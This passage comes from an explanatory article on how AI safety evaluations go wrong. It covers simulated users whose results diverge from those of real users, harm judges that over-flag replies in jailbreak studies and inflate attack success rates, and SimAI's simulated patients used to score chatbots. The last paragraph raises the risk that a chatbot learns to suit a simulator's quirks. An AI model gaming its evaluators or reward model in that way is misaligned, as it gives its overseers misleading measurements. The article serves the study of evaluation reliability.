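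An average can hide these errors. Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks on which the assistant succeeded with simulated users half the time on average, which is close to its 45.2% success rate with real Americans. But on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of real ones, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The simulated users also matched real results less closely for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a company that relied on them could easily miss the group its assistant served worst.

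Judge models also make mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models and had people check 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. People rated 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently because it swapped two percentages.) The paper corrects a reported attack success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. At 22%, a reported rate of 40% would become about 9%. The problem is worse for attacks that try many times and count any flagged reply as a success, because the judge could wrongly flag a reply on each try.

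Four other judges did little better than guessing on a balanced sample of these replies. The test was unusually hard because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. The four judges would probably do much better on ordinary replies. No human checked the replies that the first judge had passed as safe, so the audit can't measure how much harm judges miss. WildGuard, which scored HarmAmp and supplied Self-RedTeam's training labels, was not among the judges tested.

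Clinicians don't agree much about mental-health conversations either. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.41, and the ratings of SIM-VAIL's judge correlated with those of individual clinicians at 0.49. The judge agrees with a clinician about as well as another clinician does, which is reassuring about the judge but less so about any single rating.

The errors skew results in different directions, so no single correction can fix all the published figures. Cooperative simulated users make a chatbot look safer than it is, users instructed to provoke failure make it look more dangerous, and a judge that flags harmless replies makes attacks look more successful.

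In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated patients more realistic by modelling why they behave as they do. One model, the Observer, turns a patient's profile into a graph of thoughts, feelings and behaviours, with arrows such as one from anxiety to difficulty concentrating. Another, the Actor, plays that patient in conversation. The Observer then tries to rebuild the graph from the conversation, and training favours conversations from which it can do this accurately. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed patients from four simulators. SimAI received the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5, but its 3.87 for staying in role was below the best rival's 4.47.

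Li and colleagues say that such ratings don't show that the graphs match what drives real patients. A clinician can judge whether a patient sounds right in a 15-minute interview, but it is much harder to know whether a real person would have reacted the same way to a different reply. The graph test can't show this, because it checks only whether the conversation matches the graph that produced it. The Actor might even learn to give hints that the Observer recognises but real patients never would.

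The researchers used SimAI to test three chatbots in long conversations with 42 simulated users. GPT-4o had the highest risk score, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then Claude Opus 4.5. They note that these scores are only as reliable as the simulator. They also suggest using simulated users to build reward models that reflect people's long-term needs, but warn that a chatbot could learn to suit the simulator's quirks instead. A quirk that slightly distorts a test score could do more harm in training, because training might reinforce behaviour that works only on simulated people.
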